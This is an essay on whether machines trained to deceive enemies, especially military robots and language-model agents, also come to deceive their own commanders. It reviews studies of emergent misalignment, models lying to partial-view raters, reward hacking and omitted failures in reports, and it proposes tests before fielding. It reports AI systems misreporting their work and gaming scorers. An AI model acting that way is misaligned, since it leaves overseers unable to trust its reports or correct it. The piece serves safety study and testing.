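Arkin asked in Technology and Society how to keep a robot's deception in its intended context. He was thinking of deception spreading from armies to civilian life, but the question also arises within a single mission, because a machine may be signalling to the enemy and to its commander in the same minute. Arkin's laboratory had tried deception on both kinds of target. It had built one robot that hid from an enemy and another that deceived someone for that person's own benefit.

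The worry has four premises.

1. To deceive well, a machine needs a model of what its target believes and of how its signals will change those beliefs.
2. This ability doesn't depend on who the target is. A machine that can predict what an enemy officer will conclude from a signal can do the same for its commander.
3. What protects the commander is therefore a classification of people as friends or enemies, together with an objective that rewards honesty to friends.
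4. Either of these can fail.

If the premises are right, a machine built to deceive the enemy might also deceive its own side, though they don't show how likely this is.

The first premise is too strong, because a machine can learn to feint by trial and error without modelling anyone's beliefs. The worry remains without that premise, though, since such a machine could also learn which reports to its commander are rewarded. In IEEE Spectrum's *AI Deception*, Heather Roff, then an analyst at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, gives battlefield swarms and cyber defence as examples of where software could learn to deceive. She also distinguishes acts of commission, such as sending false information, from acts of omission, such as withholding it. A commander has to worry about both, because a drone that leaves a failed attack out of its report will mislead a commander who assumes the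 report is complete, even though every sentence in it may be true.

### Four conditions for a deceptive weapon

An autonomous weapon would have to meet at least four conditions to deceive lawfully. It needs the technical ability to deceive. It has to distinguish accurately between friends, enemies and third parties, and between enemy objects it may attack and those it may not. It also needs a high degree of secrecy and an exceptionally high degree of trust between it and its commanders, operators and teammates.

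The second condition covers the classification in the argument above. No condition in the list covers the objective, unless "trust" is meant to. But people can trust a machine that doesn't deserve it, so the condition should be that the machine is trustworthy and that its commander has good evidence of this.

Evidence that a machine reports truthfully is harder to get for a deceptive machine than for most others. Radiologists can come to trust opaque software because the hospital eventually finds out which patients were ill. If a machine's record consists mostly of its own reports, a dishonest machine could have an excellent record. Secrecy makes this harder, because when few people know what the machine is doing, few can notice a false report.

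### Mistaken identity and rewards for good news

A machine that is honest only with its own side has to identify who is asking. An enemy with a captured radio will try to pass as the commander, so designers have reason to make the machine treat unusual requests as suspect. But jamming or a change of officer can also make a genuine request unusual. Suppose the machine mistakes 1 percent of genuine requests for enemy tricks and answers them with a false position. A commander who asks 200 times a day will then get about two false positions a day, and he won't know which they are.

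A safer rule is for the machine to refuse to answer whenever the caller's identity is in doubt. It then can't mislead an impostor, but a real commander gets no answer rather than a false one.

The objective can fail even if the machine always knows who is asking. Suppose training gives the machine a reward *r* for each mission it reports as a success. Inspectors check a share *q* of the reports and impose a penalty *p* for each false one. After a failed mission, an honest report earns nothing, and a false one earns on average

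(1 − *q*)*r* − *qp*.

Lying therefore yields a net gain on average unless *p* is at least *r*(1 − *q*)/*q*. If inspectors check one report in 20, the penalty must be at least 19 times the reward.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) shows something similar with language models. The raters saw only part of each model's record. Some models deceived them from the start, and further training that rewarded task success raised the rate of deception to nearly 100 percent in all the tasks, which included role-playing and online shopping. A different evaluation method brought the rate close to zero. In the role-playing task, models trained with this method always confessed their errors but got low scores from the grading software, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have preferred the dishonest versions.

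Nobody in that experiment had trained the models to deceive an enemy. Any machine that reports on its own work can develop this fault, inside or outside a laboratory. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests in which it was reportedly more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

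### Scripts, soldiers and separate recorders

Scripted decoys have no general ability to deceive, so the argument doesn't apply to them. An emitter that plays recordings has no model of the enemy or of its commander, and it doesn't compose reports. A fault may make it send a wrong position, but ordinary testing can find faults. In all the publicly known battlefield cases, people apparently chose what the enemy would be led to believe, so this objection covers nearly everything that armies are known to have used, but not systems that learn to deceive.

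A second objection is that soldiers can deceive the enemy and stay honest with their own side. Maurin could fake a radio call to the Russians without anyone expecting him to lie to his own headquarters. Selective deception is therefore possible, but a soldier's honesty has support that a reward signal may not provide. He usually wants his side to win, he has known some of the people he reports to for months, and he can go to prison for a false report. Even so, soldiers sometimes file false reports, particularly when the truth would get them into trouble, and a badly chosen objective creates much the same problem in a machine. The comparison gives armies some reason to hope for a machine that lies only to enemies, but it doesn't show that training will produce one.

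The best objection is that designers can separate the part that deceives from the part that reports. A recorder wired to the vehicle's transmitter and satellite receiver could send the commander every position and every signal. If nobody trains the recorder on mission success, and the planning software can't write to it, it has no way to learn to send false reports.

This is nearly a complete answer for positions and transmissions. It works less well for purposes, because a log would show a disguise such as the false Red Cross network but not why a vehicle lay still. A commander could still compare the planner's account with the recorder's data and question any mismatch.

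If a single language model plans the ruse and writes the report, the two tasks can't be kept separate. It then matters whether training the model in one kind of behaviour changes the other.

### Bad habits that spread

Researchers have tested this in language models. The evidence is only indirect for weapons, since none of these experiments involved a military system.

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a small set of examples in which it wrote insecure code without warning the user. Afterwards it praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues reported that 20 percent of answers were misaligned in ordinary conversation and 65 percent when the wording of the question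 evoked coding. A control model trained on secure code did not develop the problem.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested honesty specifically in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on code, mathematics or medical advice. For each subject they used a control set of correct answers, a set with subtle errors and a set with severe errors. One of their tests, MASK, compares a model's answer to a plain question with its answer under pressure, for example when it has to promote a product that is under investigation. A model that doesn't know the truth isn't counted as lying.

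On the part of MASK that supplies the model with facts, the honesty score was 56.9 after training on correct mathematics and 34.3 after training on wrong mathematics. It was 55.1 after training on correct medical advice and 38.0 after training on wrong medical advice. Training on bad code lowered the score on disinformation tasks from 71.2 to 36.8, but training on wrong mathematics raised it.

The results of their other test were also mixed. Training on severely wrong medical advice raised the rate of deception from 22 percent in the control to 34 percent. These percentages are consistent with 39 deceptive answers out of 176 and 61 out of 177, a difference that chance would rarely produce. But after training on severely insecure code, the rate was 27 percent, the same as before any fine-tuning.

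The effect also occurs in larger models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on risky financial advice. Its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 41 percent, and its MASK honesty score fell from 56 to 46 percent. The researchers then adjusted the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty. This raised the honesty score to between 75 and 79 percent, higher than before the training on risky advice, but more than 20 percent of the model's answers in the other test were still misaligned. It may therefore be possible to repair a machine's honesty without fixing all of its other misaligned behavior.

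*"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) comes closer to training a manipulator. Its models learned narcissistic, psychopathic or Machiavellian traits, then did a separate task in which they could lie. The models labeled "Dark" told an average of 1.44 deceptive lies, compared with 1.03 for models without the training. The Machiavellian models averaged 1.43, slightly fewer than the other two kinds.

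It is uncertain how reliable these figures are. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the damage varies a lot between questions. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), earlier work found that the measured rate can shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

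In these experiments, a model that writes insecure code without warning harms the person it is supposed to help, whereas a military decoy that fools the enemy helps its commander. If bad habits spread because the model has learned to act against its user, learning to deceive an enemy on the user's behalf might not have the same effect.

### Permission to lie about trivia

In a second control, Betley and colleagues trained a model on the same insecure code, but the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. The broad misalignment did not appear. If this result held in general, an army could prevent broad misalignment by making clear during training that deception is permitted against the enemy.

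Dubiński and colleagues revisited this control and found that it had hidden part of the problem. On the standard questions, a version of GPT-4.1 trained this way still gave almost no misaligned answers. When they reworded the questions to resemble the teacher's requests, 7.1 percent of its answers were misaligned. GPT-4o trained on the same data showed hardly any effect.

They also tested inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the bad behaviour or permits it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) proposes that if a model already follows such an instruction, training puts less pressure on it to change its general behaviour. The model may then show the bad behaviour only when something in the prompt triggers it. This sounds ideal for an army, which wants a machine that deceives only on a signal.

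In the experiment most like a military ruse, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 trivia questions with confident, obviously wrong answers. They paired these with an instruction to lie about trivia and handle everything else truthfully and helpfully. Then they asked the models questions unrelated to trivia.

| Model and training | Wording of the test | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
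| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching | Standard questions | Near 0% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching | Resembles the teacher's request | 7.1% |
| GPT-4.1, secure code (control) | Either of the above | Near 0% |
| GPT-4.1, trivia lies it wrote itself | Same instruction as in training | 11.6% |
| GPT-4.1, trivia lies from another model | Same instruction as in training | 21.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, trivia lies from another model | Same instruction as in training | 18.4% |
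| DeepSeek-V3.1, trivia lies with written reasoning | Same instruction as in training | 3.1% |

So GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about one time in nine while under an instruction to be truthful about everything except trivia. The permission limited the damage, since the model behaved well without the instruction, but it didn't confine the damage to trivia. Training on reasoning that explained why the user wanted a wrong answer helped a good deal. (In the DeepSeek experiment the instruction was longer and presented the lies as a game, so the two models' figures aren't directly comparable.)

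The triggers could also be hard to predict. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 learned an unwanted persona while instructed to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Some of the trained models also took on the persona when told never to adopt unexpected characters. If military systems behaved like this, an order not to deceive might trigger deception because it resembles the order to deceive. This isn't a general rule, since a different instruction worked much better, and the opposite order caused no trouble when GPT-4.1 trained on its own trivia lies.

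An instruction that suppresses a behaviour well may also trigger it strongly. A second paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) finds that the more strongly an instruction brings out the bad behaviour before training, the less of it remains afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues cite a small experiment in which the instructions that protected best also triggered the behaviour most strongly when researchers used them again.

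Results from reinforcement learning, which a military system would be more likely to use, are more encouraging. Researchers at Anthropic reported that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent in models that had learned to exploit flaws in how their tasks were scored. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that models trained with such prompts scored about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. Anthropic's tests didn't repeat the training instruction, though, so they could have missed behaviour that the instruction triggers.

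*Shallow Beliefs* also tried using documents to teach a model that this kind of cheating was compatible with good behaviour. The model then defended that view in debate and under hostile questioning, but the cheating still made it misbehave elsewhere. An army therefore can't rely on a machine to follow the rule that ruses are only for enemies just because it can recite it.

Other methods work inside the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the spread of misalignment to a pattern of internal activity that exists before fine-tuning. Blocking this pattern throughout the harmful fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero, but editing the model afterwards did not remove the disposition. Nobody knows whether training a model to deceive a military opponent would activate the same pattern.

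### Training against opponents

The most direct test of this worry would be to train a model to deceive opponents and then measure its honesty towards its own users. No published study appears to have done this. The training in the Avalon study gave players reason to mislead opponents, but the players had no commander to report to.

*Evolving Deception* (2026) found that language-model agents that adapted solely to win drifted towards deception, and that their deceptive strategies carried over to new situations better than honest ones did. The researchers call deception a "meta-skill" that doesn't depend on context. These results support the second premise for new situations and opponents. But an agent can be skilled at deceiving new opponents without tending to deceive its own side, and competition rewards deceiving only opponents.

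Language models also deceive opponents without any special training. In *Four Bridges* (2026), a game that gives some agents information that the others lack, every frontier model tested deceived other agents, although nobody had told the models to deceive. The average rate was 73 percent, with a range of 6 to 100 percent. This range suggests that an army's choice of model could matter a great deal.

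Honesty also seems to carry over to new settings. Two methods developed to make models more honest elsewhere also reduced deception in *Four Bridges*. *When Agents Collude* (2026) found that general honesty training reduced strategic deception in situations the training hadn't covered. Having a smaller honest model supervise the training of a larger one reduced it more in all 14 combinations of model and setting.

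This is good news for a civilian assistant, but an army might find that training a machine to report honestly makes it worse at fooling the enemy. If honesty spreads this easily from one target to another, it is more plausible that dishonesty does too, which gives some support to the worry that a machine trained to deceive the enemy will also deceive its own side. But honesty and dishonesty may spread differently, and an experiment to compare them would have to train the same model in both.

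Most of this evidence comes from text. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compares its own three-dimensional game with earlier tests of deception by language models, many of which used only written conversation. It cites a study of one such game in which stronger models deceived better mainly by talking more persuasively, not by acting differently. A vehicle that feints north deceives through its movements, possibly without using any words. It is unknown whether practice at feinting would affect the honesty of the vehicle's written reports.

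### What to measure before fielding

A test of a deceptive military system should compare at least three versions of it: the system before deception training, one trained on the same missions without any reward for deceiving, and one that has learned to deceive. If the third version files more false reports than the second, the deception training is the likely cause. Without the second version, testers couldn't tell whether the extra missions had merely made the system less competent.

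The main measurement is the share of reports to friendly users that contain a false statement or leave out something important. Testers need an independent source of truth, such as cameras on the range or a recorder that the system can't alter. They should count refusals separately. They should also record how often the system mistakes a friend for an enemy and what it does when it can't identify the caller.

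Testers should ask for reports in the conditions where dishonesty is most likely. The experiments by Dubiński and colleagues suggest asking during a ruse, on the same radio network, in words that resemble the order to deceive and the order to stop. Testers should also ask after a failed mission, when many objectives penalize honesty. In *When Agents Collude*, models that worked together kept up their deceptions more often under follow-up questions, so testers should question the machines in a swarm while they operate as a group.

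The results for each condition should stay separate, because an average can hide a serious failure. Suppose 10 percent of a system's reports during a ruse are false, and none are false otherwise. If only one report in 50 is made during a ruse, the overall rate of false reports is 0.2 percent, which might look acceptable to someone who didn't know they all occurred during ruses.

A clean result from a short test also means little. If a system makes no false reports in *n* independent trials, testers can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. The standard test in the emergent misalignment experiments consists of eight questions, each asked 100 times, so a perfect score rules out rates above roughly 0.4 percent at that confidence level. To show that a system misreports less than once in 1,000 reports, testers would need about 3,000 correct reports in every condition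 they care about.

Testers should run the ruses again after any honesty training to see whether they still work on the people playing the enemy. They could also insert known false reports and measure how often commanders act on them, much as the agent-transparency experiments measured how often operators followed bad advice.

A system that keeps learning after it is tested needs to be tested again. Hu and colleagues simulated an assistant that kept training on its conversations with users, and found it became less honest even when only 10 percent of those users were biased. Officers who respond better to good news than to bad could have a similar effect on a machine that learns from their reactions.
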